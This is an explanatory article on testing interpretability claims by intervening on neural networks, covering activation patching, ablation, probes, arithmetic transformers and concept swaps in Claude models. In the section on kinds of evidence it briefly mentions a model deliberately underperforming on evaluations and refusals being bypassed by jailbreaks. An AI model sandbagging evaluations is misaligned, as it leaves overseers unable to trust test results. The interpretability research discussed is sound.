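# Testing whether a neural network is understood by intervening on its internals, from concept swaps to weight matrices

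## Why change a network's internals instead of only watching what it does

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training on examples sets the constants in these steps, so nobody writes down the method the network ends up using. Researchers have to propose an explanation afterwards and test whether it's true.

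In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite several persuasive interpretations that later turned out to be false. One way to check an explanation is to change a value inside the network (an intervention), let the rest of the computation run as usual, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

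A neural network needs explaining even though anyone with a copy can print every number in it. Stanford AI Lab grants in a blog post on causal explanation that one can walk through all the operations, but says this doesn't answer people's questions, such as whether the model will cope with a new kind of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine neuroscientists who could record and alter brain activity without limit, and recall the old view that they would still be far from explaining thought. People who study neural networks already have that kind of access, but they lack a description that is both true of the network and short enough to understand.

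### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much interpretability work uses the terminology of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96. Each layer takes the residual stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable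 that token is as the next one.

Each layer has two halves. The attention half consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. A head has four matrices. Its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K turn the vectors in the stream into queries and keys, and the match between the query at position i and the key at position j sets a share A_ij: how much position i takes from position j. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O govern what gets moved. If x_j is the stream at position j, the head adds this to the stream at position i:

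W_O × (sum over j of A_ij × W_V × x_j)

Separate matrices determine where an attention head takes information from and what information it takes, so a researcher can change one without changing the other.

The other half is a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. One matrix multiplies the position's vector, a non-linear function transforms each resulting number, and a second matrix maps the numbers back into the stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their 2021 analysis, partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

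The entries of all these matrices are weights. Training fixes them, and the model then uses the same weights on every input. Everything the model computes from an input (the stream, the queries and keys, the shares A_ij, the neurons' values) is an activation, and activations differ from input to input. The model answers "Rome" to "The Colosseum is in" and "Paris" to "The Louvre is in" because the two prompts produce different activations under the same weights.

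### Rival algorithms with the same outputs

The reason to intervene on a network's internals is that many procedures can compute the same function, and someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which one the network is running.

Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers without error. Suppose one person claims that the network adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to their sum, while another claims that it adds the last two first. Testing more inputs can't show which claim is right, because (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c).

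A network that sums three numbers might add the first two first or the last two first. Both orders give the same outputs, but changing the network's internals can distinguish them. A researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 3, 5), which gives 9, and on a source input, (4, 5, 6), which gives 15. The researcher then runs the base input again, but replaces the value at the place that supposedly holds the partial sum with the value from the source run. If the network adds the first two numbers first, the imported partial sum is 4 + 5 = 9, the third number is still the base's 5, and the output is 14. If it adds the last two first, the imported sum is 5 + 6 = 11, the first number is still 1, and the output is 12. Neither 14 nor 12 is the sum of either input, and the network produces such an answer only because of how it computes the sum internally.

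More than two outcomes are possible, since the chosen place might hold something neither party thought of. The arithmetic below assumes that it holds only one quantity and that the rest of the network works from the base input.

| What the overwritten place holds | Output on the base input after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |
| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| The second number | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 |
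| The first number | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The sum of the first and third | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| The sum of the first two | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The complete sum | 15 |

Two rows give 12, so an output of 12 refutes the claim that the place holds the sum of the first two numbers but doesn't establish that it holds the sum of the last two. A place that stores only the first number would also give 12. A source of (10, 5, 6) distinguishes these two possibilities, because the output would be 18 if the place holds the first number and still 12 if it holds the sum of the last two. A source of (4, 5, 8) would not distinguish the two orders of addition, because both predict 14. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and Stanford AI Lab asks for agreement between algorithm and network across all inputs before saying that the place plays the role of the partial sum.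 Interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts, can be below 100% even in a network whose ordinary answers are all correct.

Geiger and colleagues use the idea to define what it means for a system to carry out an algorithm. The system and the algorithm must behave the same way both when undisturbed and when someone forces a step to take another value. The second requirement rules out the rival in the addition example.

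### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about how a network works comes from its outputs on ordinary inputs, its outputs on altered inputs, the information a probe reads from its activations, and the effects of changing its internals.

Outputs on ordinary inputs show how well a network does a task. Altering the inputs can also show which parts of them the network uses. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which one could discover by cropping out the fingers. Changing an input is also an intervention, and Stanford AI Lab treats it as one on a causal model with just two variables, input and output. It can distinguish between rival explanations that differ over which parts of the input matter. The two orders of addition don't differ over that, so changing the input can't distinguish between them.

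A probe is a simple classifier, or another simple formula, that researchers train to predict information from a network's activations. If it predicts well on fresh examples, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In the adding network, for example, a linear probe that gives weight 1 to the first two numbers and weight 0 to the third will "find" the partial sum in the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, that probing can return many false positives because parts of a network often correlate with a concept without passing its influence on to the output. Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to suggest hypotheses.

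Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability evidence by the rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder and ask what a researcher can claim at each rung. Suppose a language model refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer causes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If forcing those activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, and it gives no guarantee about untried jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The top rung concerns individual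 cases, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with.

They also give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but holding a magnet near them does. The differences an investigator can detect depend on what she can do to the object.

Behavioural tests are still often better than interventions for refuting an explanation on new kinds of input, and they nearly always take less work. If the adding network returns nonsense for negative numbers, the explanation that it adds numbers in general is wrong, however many swaps on positive numbers have succeeded. Those swaps can't show otherwise because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, such results hold for the prompts tested and don't automatically carry over to others.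 Ordinary inputs also leave the network in states that it reaches on its own, while an edit may push it into a state that no input ever produces. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that behavioural data help researchers sketch plausible mechanisms in the first place, and criticises the field for overlooking much of what such data can offer.

Sharkey and colleagues raise the possibility of a model that deliberately underperforms on evaluations. Its test results would then be a poor guide to what it can do, and evidence from its internals might be the only kind that helps.

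### Removing a part, and replacing its value

Ablation removes the contribution of part of a network. The researcher runs the model and replaces that part's activation with zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. If the model then fails at a task, it was relying on that part, or at least on the part having a normal value. The choice of replacement can change the result, and zero is not a neutral choice because an activation of zero doesn't inherently mean "absent".

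Zeroing an activation removes all the information it carries at once. While a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the landmark, but also the fact that the sentence is in English and that it states a location. Losing any of these might spoil the answer. Activation patching avoids this problem by replacing an activation with the one from a second, carefully chosen run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running the model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting, say, the output of one MLP layer with the saved version. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats the process for every other layer. Both sentences are English statements about where a landmark stands, so the logits should move only when the patched part handles the difference between the landmarks.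 Other pairs of sentences can be used to test for other differences. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum tests which parts track language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" tests which parts determine the fact the model retrieves.

Mueller and colleagues express the size of such an effect as a difference. Let m be some measure of the output for input x, and let z be the internal value under study. The indirect effect of changing z from its natural value z₁ to another value z₂ is

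m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. For the adding network with input (1, 3, 5), the natural partial sum is 4, the imposed one is 9, and the effect is 9 − 14 = −5.

Patching can run in two directions. The model shows the behaviour on the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Putting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests for necessity. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on the clean value. Putting an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests for sufficiency. If the behaviour returns, the clean value was enough to restore it.

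Heimersheim and Nanda use toy circuits to show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose a part C fires only if A and B both do. Corrupting A in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary. Restoring A in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, so A isn't sufficient. If C instead fires when either A or B does, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B still makes C fire. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would miss A in one of the two circuits.

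Real models contain something like the second arrangement. After researchers ablate certain attention heads, other heads that normally contribute little take over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda report a case where these backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation showed less than a third of the original part's effect. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because an activation late in the network already contains the results of everything upstream. Restoring it can bring back the behaviour without showing that this part could have produced it alone.

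### Predict, intervene, compare

The general test of an explanation is to predict from it what a particular change to the network should do, make the change, and compare the result with the prediction. The prediction should come first and be specific, such as "The output will be 14." Predicting only that the output will change is a poor test, because nearly any crude change to a network does that.

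An explanation should also predict which changes will have no effect. If the adding network keeps its partial sum in one place and the third number in another, then a swap anywhere else should leave the answer at 9. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states as a control, and combining patching with ablation and with prompts not used to form the hypothesis. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control, which measures how much of an effect any disturbance of the same size at the same place would have produced. Without such a comparison, a large effect may show only that the network is sensitive to changes at that place.

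A prediction can still come true for the wrong reason. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites the finding that patching a few directions of an activation can flip a model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model doesn't use. The usual checks of necessity and sufficiency don't detect this. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose that they are assuming this hasn't happened, and whether they assume the parts they patched are the only ones involved.

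Interventions rule out more rival algorithms than outputs do, but they may leave more than one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and in which a single algorithm matched several places inside it. That seems a good reason to treat a passed test as ruling out particular rivals, and to name them.

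### Levels of intervention

Researchers can intervene on anything from an idea that a person would recognise down to one number in a matrix.

| Level | What the researcher changes | Which runs it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | How much of one idea an activation contains, for instance one country exchanged for another | The edited run |
| Variable | A quantity in a proposed algorithm, such as a partial sum, wherever the network stores it | The edited run |
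| Component | The output of an attention head, a neuron or an MLP layer | The edited run |
| Matrix | A whole table of weights, such as a head's W_V | Every run |
| Single weight | One entry in such a table | Every run |

Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around this choice of unit. They call the units mediators, because the input's influence on the output passes through them. Whole layers are few enough to test one by one, but each does so many jobs that finding an effect there explains little. Attention heads and neurons are smaller and still easy to list, but most respond to several unrelated things. A layer with n neurons also has 2ⁿ possible groups to test. Concepts and variables often lie along directions in the activations that match no single neuron. There are infinitely many such directions, so researchers have to train a tool to find one, and its results may be misleading.

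The last column of the table shows the biggest difference between the tests. An activation edit affects only one run, whereas a weight edit changes the network for every later run. Suppose the adding network multiplies each input by a weight of 1, and someone changes the second weight to 2. The network now computes a + 2b + c, so (1, 3, 5) gives 12 instead of 9, and (4, 5, 6) gives 20 instead of 15, but (1, 0, 5) still gives 6. An explanation of that weight has to predict all of these results, including the one that doesn't change. For a language model, an explanation of a weight would have to predict the result for every text that anyone might type in.

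A single weight in a transformer also doesn't always mean something on its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual entries in those matrices would then have different values.

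## Information that can be read but is not used: small models that do arithmetic

Arithmetic is useful for comparing probes with interventions because researchers know every correct intermediate value. In 234 + 158, for example, the units column sums to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens. A researcher can use a probe to look for that carry, then intervene to check whether the model uses it to produce the tens digit.

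### A model that adds three-digit numbers

*What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a transformer with 599,296 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and three layers of four attention heads each. The model learned to add three-digit numbers extremely well, and the post reports a search for where the answer first appears inside it. Linear probes seemed to find it easily. On sums they hadn't trained on, they read the output digits perfectly just before the model wrote them, and the carries almost perfectly.

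The author then patched activations from one sum into another. Patching some parts of the attention layers had strong, specific effects on the answer, so these parts became candidate mechanisms. The author froze the list and tested it on sums that had not been used to choose it. To pass, a candidate had to show its effect in both directions, leave unrelated answer digits unchanged and hold up against explicit controls. Some candidates passed, but others failed even though they had matched the arithmetic very well on the sums used to find them.

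This is one person's experiment, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. The author says the code, protocols and results are in a public GitHub repository, but the post gives no effect sizes and doesn't say how many candidates passed. The post is best read as a description of a good protocol and a report that the protocol rejected some explanations that had looked right.

### One carry, patched both ways

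Suppose a model computes 234 + 152 = 386, where no column carries. Changing the last digit of 152 to 8 gives 234 + 158 = 392. The units column now sums to 12, so the units digit becomes 2, and the carry raises the tens digit from 8 to 9. A researcher suspects that one attention head's output holds this carry, so she patches that output from the second sum into the first.

If she's right, the model should answer 396, with the tens digit one higher because of the carry. The hundreds digit should still be 3, and the units digit should still be 6 because the model is still adding the first sum's 4 and 2. Patching in the other direction should remove the carry and turn 392 into 382.

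But she would also see 396 if the head held the finished tens digit, 9. She can distinguish the two explanations with another source, 214 + 138 = 352, where the units column again carries but the finished tens digit is 5.

| What the head's output holds | 234 + 152 after a patch from 234 + 158 | 234 + 152 after a patch from 214 + 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 386 | 386 |
| The carry out of the units column | 396 | 396 |
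| The finished tens digit | 396 | 356 |
| The finished units digit | 382 | 382 |
| The units digit of the second number | 392 | 392 |

Each part of the forum post's protocol guards against a false conclusion. Patching in both directions would reveal whether any disturbance of the head pushes the tens digit up, because the patch that adds a carry would succeed and the patch that removes one would fail. Checking the other digits would reveal a head that holds the raw digit 8, because the units digit would change too. A natural control is to patch from 234 + 153, which also has no carry, and check that the tens digit stays at 8.

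Testing on held-out sums helps rule out heads that look right only by chance. A search through all twelve heads, each at several token positions, will probably turn up a few of these. But held-out sums won't reveal a mistake in how the researcher pairs them. If every source has the same tens digits as the base, a head that holds the finished tens digit will still look like a carry head, however many new sums she tries.

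Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, ran a similar patch on Mistral-7B, a general language model with about 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of sums in which a later digit decides whether the answer starts with, for example, 5 or 6. While the model processed the sum without a carry, they replaced the later digit's value vector (the information attention heads take from that digit) with the one from the sum with a carry. For the simplest carries, a few heads changed the probability of the higher digit by up to 50%.

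They then blocked the two most influential heads from reading the column that produces the carry. In Gemma-7B, another language model, accuracy on sums with a simple carry fell from 99.33% to 1.47%. Blocking randomly chosen heads in the same layer left it at 96.84%. The model's answers were one too low, which is much more informative than the fall in accuracy alone because it means the model was still adding the digits in the column and had lost only the carry. However, the patching experiment measured only the first digit of the answer, not whether the other digits stayed the same.

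### A formula that the probes found and the output didn't use

Probes can also make a whole algorithm look plausible. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. Each prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 on the right. In base 7, for example, 500 is 1313, because 500 = 1 × 343 + 3 × 49 + 1 × 7 + 3, so the digit in position 2 is 3. A formula gives the answer directly:

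digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean "round down", and "mod B" means "take the remainder after dividing by B". In this example, the steps are to calculate 7² = 49, divide 500 by 49 to get about 10.2, round down to 10, and take the remainder, which is 3. A model that followed the formula would have to hold each of these numbers somewhere on the way to the answer.

Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different random starting points, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base not seen in training. Linear probes then predicted each step of the formula from the residual stream, and were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

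- For B^D, R² reached 1.00 at the token that gives D, in the earliest layer.
- For N / B^D, with or without rounding, it reached 0.96 at the same token, in layer 2 (the count starts at 0).
- For the final digit, it reached 0.94 at an output position, in the last layer.

The quantities appear in roughly the order in which the formula needs them. D comes last in the prompt, so attention could have brought N and B to that token, and the results look as if the model computes the quotient there and sends it to the output. A linear formula applied directly to N, B and D reached at most 0.50, so the ease of combining the inputs doesn't fully explain the results.

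In a second control, probes could already read the intermediate quantities from the same networks before training, when their weights were random, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's probe score and a perfect score. A network with random weights can't do the task, so a high probe score alone doesn't show that the model has learned to compute a step and use it.

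Darade and Thorat then blocked the output positions from reading the D token. Blocking this in all ten layers cut accuracy to 32.06%, so the model relies on this route. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35.06%. The output depends mainly on what it reads in the early layers. Probes read the quotient best a little later, but they can already read it in the early layers, so the ablations alone don't show what information the output takes from the D token.

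Patching can test whether the output positions use the quotient from the D token. The researchers ran a second prompt, the donor, and replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the D token with the donor's. They did this in every layer and changed nothing else. Suppose the original prompt asks for the digit at position 2 of 500 in base 7, and the donor has 700 in place of 500. If the D token supplies the quotient, the answer should change from 3 to 0, because 700 / 49 rounds down to 14, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 7. If the D token supplies only D, the answer should stay at 3, because both prompts ask for position 2.

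The answers never changed when the donor differed only in N or only in B. When it differed only in D, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The output gets the requested position from the D token. Probes can also read the quotient from that token, but the quotient doesn't affect the answer by this route.

Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient the model computes but does not send on may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a calculation that is useful at the output may also run at the D token, where the result is not needed. The interpretability researcher Joshua Batson suspects something similar about a language model in which a probe was about as confident at layer 5 as at layer 20. He doubts that the model had done any active computation by layer 5, and thinks attention had only spread the information around before the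 MLPs used it.

The study's title is broader than its result. Darade and Thorat refute only the explanation that the probes suggested, in which the D token supplies the output with a quotient. The model may still follow the formula at the output positions, which they didn't analyze in detail.

### Carries and borrows in a family of models

Interventions don't always contradict the probes. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) worked out how small transformers add whole numbers in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. A later, much expanded version, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, covers 46 models that add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 get more than 99.99% of answers right, on numbers of up to 13 digits.

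These models write the answer from left to right, which makes carrying harder than it is on paper. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, only the units column reaches 10. Every other column sums to 9 and passes the carry along, so the model has to take account of all five columns before it can write the first digit. In the proposed algorithm, the model sorts each column into one of three classes:

- a sum of 10 or more always carries;
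- a sum of 9 carries only if a carry arrives from the right;
- a sum of 8 or less never carries.

Combining these classes from column to column settles every carry. Subtraction works in much the same way, with borrows in place of carries.

Quirke and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at one token position with its average, then recording which answer digits went wrong and on which kinds of sum. They also searched automatically for parts that attend to the right digits and affect the right part of the answer. Their first two hypotheses about the algorithm failed these tests. The version that passed predicts where to find each step, and they found the same set of steps in every accurate model, though the heads that carried them out differed between models.

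Ablation alone cannot show that a part holds a carry, so the researchers also patched activations in four of the models, two that only add and two that also subtract, and checked whether the answers flipped as the algorithm predicts. Patching also showed that a five-digit model computes a carry early, then works it out again from the digits when it reaches a later digit, rather than simply reusing the early value. It uses the early value only when the two disagree.

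The result is good evidence that those four models use a carry-and-borrow algorithm. The other accurate models have parts with the right connections and effects, and the claim that they run the same algorithm rests mostly on that resemblance. Even in those four, the researchers haven't shown that any single head identifies the column that decides a carry. All these models are small and specialized, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large language models add this way.

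### When a patch changes nothing

A patch can have no effect even when the model uses the information. The researcher may have patched the wrong place, or the information may also travel by routes she didn't patch, which keep the answer unchanged.

In the base-digit experiment, the patch was probably not in the wrong place, because the same patch on the same route changed nearly every answer when the donor had a different D. That would be hard to explain if the patch had missed the information the output takes from the D token. The worry about several routes was justified for D itself. When Darade and Thorat patched only layer 1, the models gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time, and patching all layers raised this to 99.84%.

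N and B must reach the output somehow, since the models get the answers right. Darade and Thorat searched backwards from the output for the attention links that matter, then blocked the rest. With about a fifth of the links, counted separately in each layer, the models still scored 93.40%. N, B and D reach the output by mostly separate paths in this reduced network. Darade and Thorat judged links one at a time, so they could have missed routes that can substitute for each other. But the links they kept are enough for most of the correct answers, so the models don't need a missed route for those, although they may have one.

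Quirke and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in a model that both adds and subtracts. They kept only the parts that had appeared important in their ablation tests and destroyed everything else. The model still gave the right sign but got some subtraction digits wrong. The missing parts were attention heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. Patching any one of them did almost nothing, because the others compensated. Patching them as a group changed the digit every time, and a matched control patch never did.

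Restoring about ten of the missing parts brought subtraction back to at least 94% accuracy, whereas adding the same number of randomly chosen parts barely helped. The test used only one training run per model, but it is a clear case where testing parts one by one would have led researchers to reject a true explanation.

Sometimes a patch has little effect because the model barely performs the computation. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the chain of columns that a carry has to cross from one to two, the largest effect of patching a head in Mistral-7B fell from about 50% to 2%. Part of the drop might be because the carry information travels by more routes. But beyond the simplest carries, the model barely distinguished sums where the carry arrives from sums where it doesn't, so there may have been little carry information to find.

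The post *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* doesn't mention patching heads in groups, so a candidate head that failed there may play no part in carrying, or it may be one of several heads that do the same job.

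## Swapping one concept for another inside Claude

A researcher who studies addition knows in advance which numbers to look for inside the model. Large language models are harder to study this way. When one of them completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", it presumably represents "spider" at an intermediate step, but nobody can say beforehand where in the network. Patching in an activation from a prompt about another animal would also change much more than which animal the model represents.

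*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which narrows the edit to one concept. At each layer, it gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can replace "spider" with "ant" in an activation and leave the rest unchanged. The team works at Anthropic and tested the method on the company's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

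### A direction for every token

A tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and one token position slightly shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. For a small enough change, doubling the change doubles the shift, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe how the shift depends on the change. Its entry in row i and column j is the shift in the i-th number of a final vector per unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ.

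The Jacobian of a single prompt mixes up what a direction does in general and what that prompt happens to use it for. In a quiz where the right answer is "yes" for any animal with eight legs, more "spider" in the stream makes the model more likely to say "yes", but that's a fact about the quiz. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over a thousand passages of ordinary text. Within each passage they average over every position t where a change could occur and every position t′ from there onwards:

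J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Averaging mostly cancels effects specific to one passage and leaves the usual effect of a change at layer ℓ on the tokens the model produces, now or later.

J takes a vector from layer ℓ to the final layer, where the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into logits. Like W_U, the product W_U J has one row per token, and that row is the token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. On average over contexts, moving an activation along the "spider" vector raises the "spider" logit faster than moving it in any other direction.

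The researchers read an activation by multiplying it by J, rescaling it as the model does before unembedding, multiplying the result by W_U and sorting the tokens by score. For the question about webs, "spider" shows up in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sorted lists are mostly noise in the first third of the network and become predictions of the next token in the last few layers.

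Two older tools produce similar lists. The logit lens applies W_U directly to the middle layers, as if J changed nothing. The tuned lens uses a separate map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the output better than the J-lens at every depth, but it does so by skipping intermediate steps. In one question, the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The tuned lens puts "red" at the top of its list from 38% of the way through the network, whereas the J-lens shows "Mars" first. As with the probes on arithmetic models, accurate reading didn't guarantee that an intervention would work. Swaps along tuned-lens or logit-lens directions changed the models' answers less often than J-lens swaps did.

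The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining all the J-lens vectors could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined. Their J-space is the set of vectors that are sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the J-space vector closest to it, and the remainder is everything else. The J-space part never explains more than a tenth of the variance in the activations.

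### How the swap works

Call the J-lens vector of the concept to remove v_s and that of the concept to insert v_t. The researchers put them side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and compute

c = V⁺h

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to building the activation h. They then exchange the two entries, which gives σ(c), and change the activation by the difference:

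h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let v_s = (1, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (3, 0.5), so there is a lot of the first concept and a little of the second. The activation is then 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.3, 0.4). Swapping the amounts gives 0.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.3, 2.4), a change of (−1, 2). If the activation had a third component at right angles to both vectors, the swap would not change that component.

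The pseudoinverse is needed because the two vectors overlap. Measuring how far h points along each vector separately would give 3.3 and 2.3, but most of the 2.3 comes from the first concept, through that overlap. The separate measurements would therefore overstate how much of the second concept the activation already contained.

Unlike activation patching, a coordinate swap needs no second prompt. It changes the activation only along v_s and v_t, but if a third concept's vector points partly in the direction of either one, the swap also changes the amount of that concept.

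### From eight legs to six

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" and "ant" at every token position of the question about webs. Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

They got a similar result with a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model writes "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" already appears in the J-lens at the start of that second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The model wrote "morning" before it reached the rhyme, so the planned ending affects the words that come before it.

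Because a single example could succeed by chance, the researchers also ran 50 two-hop questions, which require the model to identify an unnamed thing from a description and then recall a fact about it. For each question, they swapped the unnamed thing for a random alternative of the same kind, and counted a success only if the model's top choice became the answer that fitted the alternative. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An edit that merely disrupted the model would cause errors, but would be unlikely to produce the specific answer that fitted the alternative, such as the number of legs on the substituted animal.

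### Whether the swap brings in the answer

The answer could also change from "8" to "6" in a simpler way. The "spider" vector might point partly towards the vector for "8", and the "ant" vector partly towards the vector for "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap some of the answers, and the model wouldn't need to look up anything about ants.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate concepts (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) at different depths. If swapping the concepts worked only because it also partly swapped the answers, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. On the successful Sonnet 4.5 trials, the concept swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. This fits a model that first identifies the animal, then uses it to find the number. Because the figure is a median, the concept swap may still have worked by directly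 changing the answer in some questions.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler alternative explanation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic had asked him to write. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might pick up a general "Frenchness" from the champagne, work out separately that the answer should be a capital, and add the two to get Paris, without first identifying France. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness, even though the model was not reasoning in two steps. Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude. If France and Paris were both mostly Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well in the middle layers, but swapping the intermediate concept works much better there.

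Another worry is that the J-lens finds just one of many directions that would work. To check, the researchers built a probe direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that hint at the same concept in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each probe direction into its J-space part, which explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance, and the remainder. They then ran the swap with each part separately on 90 two-hop questions.

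| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new concept |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space clamped | 6% |

Most of the information that the probe picks up lies in the remainder, yet the small J-space part has more than twice the effect. Much of the remainder's 28% appears to have come indirectly, through the J-space. Later layers could take the new concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, which would then change the answer. In the last row, the researchers blocked that route by holding the original concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run, and the effect nearly vanished. This also keeps the original concept at its usual strength, so part of the drop may come from the old concept competing with the new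 one.

The same split gave an even clearer result when the model was asked to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-lens vectors of "Soccer" and "Rugby" makes Sonnet 4.5 report rugby. Across many such categories, swapping along the J-space part of a separately built concept vector put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none under the clamp. This result is less surprising than the one for two-hop questions, because the J-lens finds directions that make the model say things.

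### One swap and sixteen kinds of question

If the J-lens vector for France stands for France, the same swap to China should work whatever the question is about. The answer should change to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on sixteen question templates, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, which allowed twelve swaps per template and 192 trials in total. The correct answer for the new concept ranked first in 76 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

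The country swaps are hard to explain by supposing that the vectors carry the answers rather than the concept. The vector for China would have to partly encode Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and the model would have to select the right one for each question. That explanation is barely different from saying that the vector represents China.

At normal strength, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, but the success rate varied widely between categories. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, mostly months. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer and ranked the expected new one lower.

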